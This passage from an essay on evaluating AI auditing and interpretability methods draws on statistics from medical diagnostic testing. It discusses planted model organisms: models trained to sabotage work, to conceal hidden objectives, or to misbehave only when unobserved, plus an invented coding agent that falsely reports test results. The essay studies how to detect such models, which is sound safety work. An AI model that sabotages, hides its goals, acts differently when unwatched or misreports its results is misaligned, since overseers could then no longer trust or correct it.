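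Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a more successful audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. The audit used about 2,100 automated test conversations and no interpretability tools. A researcher reviewing the results correctly identified all five models within two hours.

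| Audit | Planted models caught | Clean models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

The samples are too small to give useful error rates. Even if the first team's true specificity were 63 per cent, it would flag all three clean models about 5 per cent of the time. The two audits also differed in difficulty. Taylor and colleagues designed their models to fool investigators, whereas the saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes wrote openly about their goal.

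The choice of clean models made a large difference to the second audit. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the automated report and average scores, because the two benign versions also misbehaved more than the Claude model that Anthropic had released. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released model, but a threshold based on that model would probably have flagged the benign versions too.

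Clean controls should go through the same kind of training as the planted models, without the planted behaviour. Otherwise, a method may only be detecting side effects of training. Sheshadri and colleagues found one such side effect in their own models. Because of an error in the data for the stronger training against disclosure, some models had learned to continue past the end of a reply and invent the user's next message. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with that training. A method could have distinguished these models from the original Llama just by detecting the invented messages. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

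Kane and colleagues came closer to a matched design. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their replies, and trained a control for each on the same kinds of prompt but with good replies throughout. Ten prompting techniques drew out the hidden behaviour from the planted models and the controls at indistinguishable rates, so a success rate on planted models can mean little without a control.

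The pairs did differ when Kane and colleagues trained them further on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only 5 per cent of each model's parameters. In every pair, the planted model came to show the behaviour more strongly than its control. The planted models and their controls were still imperfectly matched, because the planted models had originally received about twice as many training examples. The method also requires an auditor to guess the behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues say they have not established its false positive or false negative rate.

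### Counting independent cases

Suppose an investigator had found the planted behaviour in every AuditBench model. It could still miss some behaviours in future. The upper limit on its miss rate follows from the same calculation as the limit on false positives in random networks. For n independent cases, with 95 per cent confidence,

upper limit on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The answer depends on what counts as an independent case.

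| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one tool | 896 | 0.3% |
| A model | 56 | 5% |
| A behaviour | 14 | 19% |
| A behaviour not used to tune the tools | 8 | 31% |
| An original model before planting | 1 | 95% |

Repeated runs on the same model show how reliably an investigator succeeds on it, but they add no new models. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 896 runs as separate cases when making claims about models in general. Counting the 56 models as separate cases would be reasonable only if success on one model were independent of success on the three others with the same behaviour.

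The results suggest that it says a lot. With chat alone, the investigator found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs across its four models. It found the tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The correct number of independent cases is probably somewhere between 14 and 56. A standard approximation for groups of four is

effective number of cases = 56 ÷ (1 + 3r),

where r is the correlation between results for models with the same behaviour. With r = 0.5, there are effectively about 22 cases, and the upper limit is about 13 per cent.

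Only the limit in the last row accounts for all 56 models coming from the same version of Llama. All the limits apply only to behaviours like the 14 that Sheshadri and colleagues chose.

Adding new behaviours to such a benchmark is more useful than planting the existing ones in new ways. If results for the same behaviour were perfectly correlated, planting the existing 14 in a third way would add 28 models but leave the limit at 19 per cent. Adding 14 new behaviours, with one model for each, would lower it to about 10 per cent.

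## Carrying planted-case results over to naturally trained models

An auditor wants to know how well a method will work on a model that acquired its fault in ordinary training. The auditor can estimate this from the method's sensitivity on planted cases only if planted and natural cases are about equally hard to detect. Medical researchers have the same problem when the patients in a study differ from those in a clinic, and they have measured how much this difference distorts their results.

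### Clear cases and healthy controls

Some studies of medical tests compare people who definitely have a disease with healthy volunteers, who are easy controls, as random networks are. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call these groups "the sickest of the sick" and "the healthiest of the healthy". Severe cases inflate a test's sensitivity, and healthy controls inflate its specificity.

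Two large analyses, by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006), estimated this spectrum effect. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. If a test has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, these odds are 4 and 1/4, so the ratio is 16. The table shows how many times larger the ratio was in studies with each design feature, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

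| Design feature | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases compared with healthy controls | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) |
| Only some results checked | 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) |

Multiplying the ratio by 3.0 would make the 80 per cent test appear to have 87 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and multiplying by 4.9 would make both appear to be 90 per cent. The 4.9 estimate is very imprecise because only five of the studies that Rutjes and colleagues analysed had this design.

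*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that comparing separate groups of cases and controls affects accuracy, and that such biases usually affect sensitivity more than specificity. But the size of the effect varies greatly between tests, and a later analysis of 705 studies found no statistically significant effect on average. Evaluators therefore can't correct a planted-case result by dividing it by three.

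In many planted benchmarks, researchers choose a behaviour, train a model until it shows that behaviour clearly, and may use the original model as the clean control. They decide how many planted and clean models to include, so the benchmark can't show how common the behaviour is or how often an alarm would be correct in practice.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a severely ill patient has the disease that doctors are looking for, whereas a planted mechanism may work differently from a natural one. Researchers can also make planted cases harder by training models to conceal their behaviour, so the benchmark could understate a method's accuracy as well as overstate it.

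### Traces left by planting

Training a model on narrow data can leave traces that make the planted behaviour unusually easy to discover. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces by running each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 random web texts. They recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens of each text. For each token position, they then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions over all the texts.

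They then converted these average differences into words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests. One model had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When they steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much these traces revealed, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the aim of the fine-tuning for each of 33 models. With the traces and five prompts to each version of the model, the agent identified the broad aim for 91 per cent of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. With the traces, it got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent without them.

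A method could therefore do well on these models by detecting traces that a natural model may not have. When Minder and colleagues examined ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, they found few traces or none. They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake baking all the time. Removing the average difference from the activations made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two of them better at predicting unrelated text.

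One possible remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the mixing also made some models less likely to treat the planted false facts as true, so part of the improvement may have come from a weaker planted behaviour.

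Later results make this remedy look less dependable. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' next-token predictions instead of their activations. It recovered more words related to the fine-tuning than the earlier method did, even when two unrelated texts were mixed in for every fine-tuning document. Some of the traces that mixing seemed to remove were therefore still detectable by another method.

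*The Model Organism Lottery* tested mixing on models that showed their planted behaviour about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Mixing can also introduce detectable changes of its own. In *How to train your model organism*, adding chat data made a model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, the share of reasoning passages written as bullet points rose from 1.5 to 11.1 per cent.

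The same paper recommends moving the planted model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

In one model with a planted age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before and brought the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style closer to the original model's. At 0.6 or below, the bias became too weak to count as successfully planted.

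### Whether natural mechanisms are harder to find

If current methods rely on traces of narrow training, they will probably do worse on natural mechanisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* supports this view. It used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. One method changed part of the model's original post-training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise. Activation oracles had their lowest or second-lowest accuracy on these models for essentially every quirk.

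The team also trained models to imitate the answers of other models that had a quirk. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3 per cent on these imitators, compared with 41.1 per cent on models that learned a quirk directly. This may be because the imitators were trained only on their teacher's fairly normal answers, not on the odd documents or conversations that had produced the teacher's quirk.

Auditors of naturally trained models also tend to have less to compare them with. The best results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally required the version of the model from before the quirk was planted. A company's finished model may have no earlier version that differs mainly in the fault an auditor is looking for.

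Some natural mechanisms could also be easier to find than planted ones. Planting can damage a model, and this damage, which naturally trained models don't have, can obscure the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* analysed 19 models from the same collection and found that the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

But the same researchers got mixed results when they planted biases in medical reasoning. Among models biased by a patient's race, those with better medical accuracy revealed more words related to the bias, while among models biased by gender, those with better conversational ability revealed fewer. These are correlations among models with planted biases, so they give only indirect evidence about naturally trained models.

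Concealment also affects how well planted-case results carry over. Benchmark designers sometimes train models not to admit to a behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. A natural fault might come without such training, and it might affect many kinds of conversation, giving an auditor more chances to notice it. A naturally trained model that hides its objective because it understands the audit would be much harder to audit.

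Natural mechanisms are probably harder to find than planted ones with methods that compare a model with its earlier version. For other methods, the evidence doesn't settle which are harder to find. It would be a mistake to treat sensitivity on planted cases as an upper or lower limit on sensitivity to natural ones.

### Following up natural cases

Evaluators can rely less on planted cases if they can check some natural ones. Doctors often do this by following patients over time. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had angiography, the reference test. Researchers followed the other 74 for a year and found no evidence of clots. The scans' negative predictive value was 91 per cent among the patients who had angiography, and 96 per cent if the others were counted as free of clots. The researchers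 concluded that the true figure lay in between, probably closer to 96.

If a method reports that a direction in a neural network's activations controls a behaviour, researchers can test the finding by patching that direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how this test can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. In the version below, units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always zero, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3.

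| What researchers run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the shared direction of units 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, with units 1 and 2 both replaced by their values on input 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In ordinary use, only unit 3 affects the output. The shared direction gives units 1 and 2 equal weight, so patching it raises their sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. This switches on unit 2, which is normally dormant, and changes the output exactly as patching unit 3 would. Researchers could easily conclude that the network normally uses the shared direction. Replacing the full values of both units reveals the error, because unit 2 stays at zero and the output doesn't change.

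Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model on the indirect-object task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching one direction in a multilayer perceptron reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole perceptron scored −8 per cent on the same measure. The team suggests removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on a dormant pathway.

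Researchers disagree about how often this matters. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the network produces naturally. The mismatch is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways and appear to confirm a false hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which the harmful interventions are known, so that researchers can test ways of detecting them. Meanwhile, an evaluator should treat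 a successful patch as evidence that a direction can change a behaviour, and look for separate evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

Researchers can also follow up a finding by using it to predict how the model will respond to new inputs. Suppose a method suggests that a model marks job applicants down for gaps in employment. Researchers could write 40 new pairs of applications that differ only in employment gaps, and record their predictions before running the model. They should compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions from someone who has only chatted with the model. If the method leads to 34 correct predictions and chatting leads to 33, the method has added little. Even a large advantage would support the claim about behaviour more than any particular account of the mechanism.

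Researchers can also wait for later evidence, such as user complaints, deployment logs or an investigation after an incident, but a short wait can distort estimates of a test's accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues describe a review of MRI scans for early multiple sclerosis in which follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years, and studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. AI developers replace models quickly, so a fault that occurs only in rare circumstances may not appear before the model is replaced. Developers may also retrain a model because a test flagged it, and if the fault then never appears, a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

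Some natural cases are easier to check. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese language models that censor certain topics. The researchers testing the methods did not plant this censorship, and anyone can check the censored facts against other sources. The researchers still need to show that a model has learned the facts it censors, for example by supplying the first words of an answer and seeing whether the model completes it correctly.

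### Correcting for unchecked negatives

Follow-up takes time, so evaluators may check every case that a method flags and very few of the others, which produces verification bias. In an invented example, researchers use a probe to detect false reports of test results in 1,000 transcripts from a coding agent. The probe flags 100 transcripts, and the researchers check all of them against the logs and confirm that 60 contain false reports. They also check a random sample of 90 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and find 3 false reports.

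If researchers count only the transcripts they checked, the results are:

| | False report | No false report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 3 | 87 | 90 |

The naive sensitivity is 60 of 63, or 95 per cent, and the naive specificity is 87 of 127, or 69 per cent. Both are wrong because the table includes every flagged transcript but only a tenth of the unflagged ones. To correct this, researchers multiply the bottom row by ten:

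| | False report | No false report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 30 | 870 | 900 |

The corrected sensitivity is 60 of 90, or 67 per cent, and the corrected specificity is 870 of 910, or 96 per cent. The probe misses a third of the false reports, although the naive estimate of its miss rate was only one in twenty.

The diagnostic odds ratio is 43.5 in both tables. Multiplying a whole row by ten does not change it, since the error in sensitivity cancels the error in specificity. This probably helps explain why the medical estimates for studies that checked only some results were close to 1. An evaluator who reports only the odds ratio could miss a serious bias.

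Corrections this large also occur in medicine. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of heart scans in which doctors used the scan results to help decide who should have angiography. A correction of this kind lowered the sensitivity from 98 to 65 per cent and raised the specificity from 13 to 67 per cent.

The correction assumes that the 90 checked transcripts are a random sample of the unflagged ones. If researchers choose suspicious-looking transcripts instead, they might find 12 false reports among the 90. Multiplying by ten would give 120 missed reports and a sensitivity of 33 per cent, even if the true number missed was 30. Choosing innocent-looking transcripts would lead them to overestimate sensitivity.

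Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) note in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* that data alone can't fully establish why some cases went unchecked, but researchers may know the pattern of unchecked cases if they plan the partial checking in advance. For the coding agent, this means drawing the sample with a random number generator before anyone reads the transcripts.

Even a random sample can leave a lot of uncertainty. Finding 3 false reports in 90 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.7 to 9.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The probe might therefore have missed between 6 and 85 false reports, which puts its sensitivity between roughly 41 and 91 per cent. Its specificity stays between 95 and 96 per cent. If researchers checked 300 unflagged transcripts and found 10 false reports, the range for sensitivity would narrow to roughly 52 to 81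 per cent.

The check must also be accurate. Evaluators can confirm from a log whether tests passed, but they have no comparable record of whether a model has a hidden objective. Researchers might then patch the flagged models and assume that the others have no hidden objective if nobody complains. In medicine, using different reference standards in this way raised the odds ratio by a factor of 2.2 in one analysis and 1.6 in the other. Evaluators should apply the same follow-up to every model, whatever the method's result.

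### What evaluators can do

Evaluators who rely on models with planted behaviours should plant each behaviour in several ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* recommends varying the training method, the data and the original model, and including models that learned a behaviour by imitation. It also recommends matching how often the compared models show the behaviour. Otherwise, a method may seem to fail on models trained in one way when the behaviour is just weaker in those models.

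Evaluators should report a method's sensitivity for the worst group as well as the average. If a method finds 9 of 10 models planted with documents, 8 of 10 planted with conversations and 4 of 10 planted by imitation, its average sensitivity is 70 per cent. An auditor who doesn't know which group a natural fault most resembles also needs the 40 per cent figure for the worst group. With only ten models, that figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 per cent, and the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low.

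Where natural cases can be checked, even a modest random sample of those the method did not flag is worth checking. The 90 extra checks in the coding example showed that the probe's sensitivity might be below half, which checking more flagged transcripts could not have shown.

Evaluators should then state a range for natural sensitivity and explain where it comes from. For the coding probe, the range of 41 to 91 per cent comes from random checks on natural transcripts. If there are no confirmed natural cases of hidden objectives, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from 0 to 100 per cent. An evaluator can narrow this range by assuming that natural objectives are no harder to find than the hardest planted group, which would raise the lower end to 40 per cent before allowing for the small sample. That assumption should appear next to the number so that readers can judge it.

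## Comparing methods with one another

Evaluators without confirmed natural cases can run two or more methods on the same models and compare the results. They can measure how often the methods agree, use one method or a combination of several as the reference standard, run a further test where the methods disagree, or ask a panel of experts to decide each case. Each approach introduces its own errors, and evaluators can work out the direction and size of some of them.

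### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two methods give the same result. It can be very high even for methods that have almost nothing in common, if both nearly always give a negative result. In an invented example, a probe and an activation oracle each flag 10 of 200 models as having a hidden objective. Even if they flag entirely different models, they agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%.

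| | Oracle positive | Oracle negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe positive** | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| **Probe negative** | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The raw agreement is 182 of 200, or 91 per cent, although only one model was flagged by both. Two methods that each flagged 5 per cent of models at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

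kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05, so the methods agree hardly more than they would by chance.

In real comparisons, two methods can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. A linear probe classified whether the hint had influenced the model internally, and a larger language model classified whether the written reasoning acknowledged using it. For Qwen3-8B, the two classifications matched on 81 per cent of questions, but both were positive on only 3.7 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.17.

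Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on prevalence. Suppose two methods each have 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity and make their errors independently. They agree on 82 per cent of cases at any prevalence, but kappa is 0.64 if half the models have the target condition and 0.25 if only 5 per cent do. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table and be careful about comparing kappas from studies with different prevalences.

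### Treating one method as the reference

If evaluators treat one method as the reference standard, they can calculate the other's sensitivity and specificity, but the reference's errors will distort both. In an invented example, the method being evaluated has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, while the reference has 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. The two make errors independently, and 200 of 1,000 models have the target condition. Both methods correctly flag 200 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 144 models, and the other counts can be calculated in the same way.

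| Results | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 144 | 4 | 148 |
| Only index test positive | 36 | 76 | 112 |
| Only reference positive | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Both negative | 4 | 684 | 688 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The evaluators see only the totals on the right. The reference is positive for 200 models, and the index test flags 148 of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 74 per cent. The reference is negative for 800 models, and the index test is also negative for 688 of them, so its apparent specificity is 86 per cent. Both figures are too low, because the index test was correct in 36 of its 52 apparent misses and 36 of its 112 apparent false alarms.

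Even a perfect index test would appear to have only 80 per cent sensitivity against this reference. If 2 per cent of models had the condition instead of 20 per cent, most of the reference's positives would be false alarms, and the test's apparent sensitivity would fall to about 25 per cent.

Evaluators can undo this distortion if they know the reference's error rates. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, describe a correction devised by Staquet and colleagues:

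corrected sensitivity = (index positives × reference specificity − cases positive only on the index test) ÷ [reference positives − all cases × (1 − reference specificity)].

In the example, this is (260 × 0.95 − 112) ÷ (200 − 1,000 × 0.05) = 135 ÷ 150, which recovers the true 90 per cent. A similar formula recovers the specificity.

Correcting for errors in the reference test can change a practical conclusion. In a study of 261 patients with HIV, doctors compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. The cell test's apparent sensitivity was 65 per cent, but the estimate rose to 89 per cent once the researchers allowed for the biopsy's own estimated sensitivity of 74 per cent and specificity of 91 per cent.

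However, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found two situations in which this correction is unreliable, and both seem likely in interpretability. When prevalence is below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, the correction can give impossible answers. In simulations with a prevalence of 1 per cent, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. The correction also fails when the two tests tend to make the same mistakes. The index test's apparent accuracy can then be too high, because errors it shares with the reference are counted as correct.

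### Combining methods into a reference

Choosing a rule for combining several methods into a composite reference means trading sensitivity against specificity. Suppose two methods each have 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, with independent errors. If a model counts as positive when either method flags it, the composite has 96 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. If both must flag it, sensitivity drops to 64 per cent and specificity rises to nearly 100 per cent.

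Including the index test in the composite causes incorporation bias. Suppose the evaluators of the 1,000 models count a model as positive if either the index test or the reference flags it. The index test then can't produce a false positive, because any model it flags is positive by definition. Its specificity therefore appears to be 100 per cent. If the evaluators require both to flag a model, the index test's sensitivity appears to be 100 per cent instead.

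This overlap can be hard to spot. Hong and colleagues trained their probe on labels that recorded whether the hint had shifted the model's answer probabilities by more than a threshold. They also used a second indicator, whether the hint changed the final answer. An evaluator who checked the probe against this indicator would be comparing two measures of the hint's effect on the output, so good agreement would be unsurprising.

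### Settling disagreements

In discrepancy analysis, a third test, called the resolver, checks only the cases where the first two tests disagree. It therefore can't correct mistakes that the first two share, and the resulting bias depends on how many of these there are.

Suppose evaluators use a perfect resolver on the 164 of the 1,000 models for which the index test and the reference disagree. They accept the shared result for the other 836, although both tests are wrong about 8 of them. The index test's estimated sensitivity is then 92 per cent and its specificity 90.5 per cent, both slightly higher than the true 90 per cent.

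The bias is small here because the errors are independent. Suppose instead that the reference also misses all 20 models that the index test misses, while each test's overall error rates stay the same. None of these misses goes to the resolver, so the estimated sensitivity is 100 per cent.

In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions that also send some agreed cases to the resolver, but they say more research is needed to establish whether this removes the bias. If the sample of agreed cases is random and the resolver is accurate, evaluators can scale up the results, as with the unflagged transcripts in the coding-agent example. But in interpretability the resolver is usually another imperfect method.

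A panel of experts can instead examine all the evidence about every case. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that did this. Of the 63 that reported the panel's size, 47 used two or three members. In at least 23 studies, the panel did not see the result of the test being evaluated, which prevents incorporation bias. Two studies had the panel decide twice, first without the result and then with it. An interpretability team could do the same to measure how much a probe's score changes its experts' judgments.

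Readers often can't judge how reliable a panel was. Bertens and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the studies they reviewed left out key details of the method, and only 36 per cent explained how they handled disagreements between members. A panel on hidden objectives would also have no confirmed natural cases to learn from, so its members might agree only because they share untested assumptions.

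### How far interpretability methods agree

Much of the early evidence on disagreement concerns attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six of these methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One neural network predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, using seven features such as age and number of previous crimes. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of these features were negatively correlated for some defendants.

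Agreement also varied with the unit of analysis. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole regions and 0.001 between two that scored single pixels.

Some of these measures, such as the share of top features that two methods have in common, need a correction for chance, just as raw agreement does. If each method picked five of the seven features at random, they would share 71 per cent of their picks on average, and always at least 60 per cent.

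Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, respondents either settled the disagreement arbitrarily, for example by choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

Repeated runs of a single method can also give different results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of two autoencoders one to one, and counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same match, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries four times as large, shared 30 per cent.

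Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the entries in each still had no match in any of the others. Some unmatched entries had clear meanings, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore probably misses some features that another run would find.

Changing an autoencoder's size has a similar effect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared a dictionary of 1,536 entries for GPT-2 small with one of 768. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries had no close match in the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller autoencoder reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Entries in large dictionaries could also combine simpler ones. An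 entry for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and German.

Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size and found close matches for 94 per cent of entries. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high figures like this used smaller dictionaries and an older design. They also found that the older design was more stable.

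Two autoencoders can perform about equally well with mostly different entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched entries rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet reconstruction with 5 million tokens was only modestly worse than with 500 million.

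The autoencoders may disagree because they describe the same information in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable entries cluster in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. If this explanation is right, the disagreement is less worrying for claims about a whole subspace, but it still undermines claims that a particular entry is a basic unit of the model's computation.

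Circuit searches also vary between runs, which gives a baseline for judging differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of their copying circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of the two circuits, and found values from 0.37 to 0.79. A circuit for common words and a circuit for rare words overlapped less than two circuits for the same group of words, but the gap was comparable to the variation between two runs of ACDC on the same data. Without repeated runs, researchers might have concluded that the model used different mechanisms for common and rare words.

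A circuit can be good even if it overlaps little with another circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that four search methods each found several high-quality circuits for the same task with little overlap between them. High overlap can also be uninformative, because circuits for different tasks can overlap heavily too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), EAP-IG returned component-level circuits for Gemma-2 models that overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 between different tasks, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical.

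A method that returned the same circuit for every task would have perfect overlap between runs, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out. Researchers can check for this by comparing the overlap between runs on one task with the overlap between tasks.

Different kinds of method can agree even less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked autoencoder entries from Gemma-2-9B by how closely each aligned with the direction of a truth probe, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each entry. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 entries, although this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

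Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of entries from the model's activations. Removing 16 entries that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for entries that ranked highly only for the probe and 1 per cent for random entries. When they ranked the entries on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12 and 8.5 per cent. So agreement between the rankings helped identify entries that influence the answer, though perhaps only slightly.

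In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), two gradient-based ways of scoring autoencoder entries agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. A probe's weights agreed with none of the three. Methods may agree only because they work in similar ways.

### What disagreement can mean

When two methods disagree, one or both may be wrong, or they may be answering different questions. It makes sense to check first whether the questions differ, because if they do, both methods may be right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends starting by confirming that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units.

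*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares probing directions, which detect an emphasis on certain values in Llama-3.1-8B, with steering directions, which change that emphasis. The two were no more alike than random directions. Both could still be correct, because a probe provides evidence of an association, while an intervention provides evidence of an effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) builds this distinction into a checklist for authors.

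Researchers can also create an apparent disagreement by comparing the wrong things. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions in a model's activations each separated fake cases from real ones almost perfectly, so they agreed on nearly every case. But their cosine similarity was only 0.11, which would look like disagreement if researchers compared only the directions themselves.

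If two methods answer the same yes-or-no question and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When a question has more than two possible answers, both can be wrong. For example, one auditor might report that a model flatters its users and another that it favours Russia, when its planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation.

When two methods disagree, the agreement rate alone can't show which one is at fault. Running both on negative controls and planted cases can help, though those results may not carry over to natural models. Repeating each method is also worthwhile. If two runs of a probe disagree with each other as often as the probe disagrees with an oracle, the probe's instability could account for much of its disagreement with the oracle.

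### What agreement rules out

For yes-or-no results, a simple equation shows how much evaluators can learn from counting disagreements:

total errors by both methods = disagreements + 2 × errors that both make on the same cases.

In the example with 1,000 models, the index test made 100 errors and the reference made 80. Both were wrong on 8 of the same models, so they disagreed on 164. The evaluators can see only these disagreements. They can conclude that at least one method is wrong on 8.2 per cent of models or more, since two methods with lower error rates could not disagree so often.

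Frequent disagreement between two methods can show that they aren't both highly accurate. But even if they always agree, both could be inaccurate, because they could be making the same errors. To estimate how many errors they share, evaluators need further assumptions or more methods, which the next section covers.

Agreement well above chance makes some explanations less likely, such as random noise or a quirk of one method's starting weights. But it does not show that the methods detect the target condition. In the coding example, a probe and an oracle could both be responding to failed tests instead.

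Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. If they train for consensus, the resulting agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

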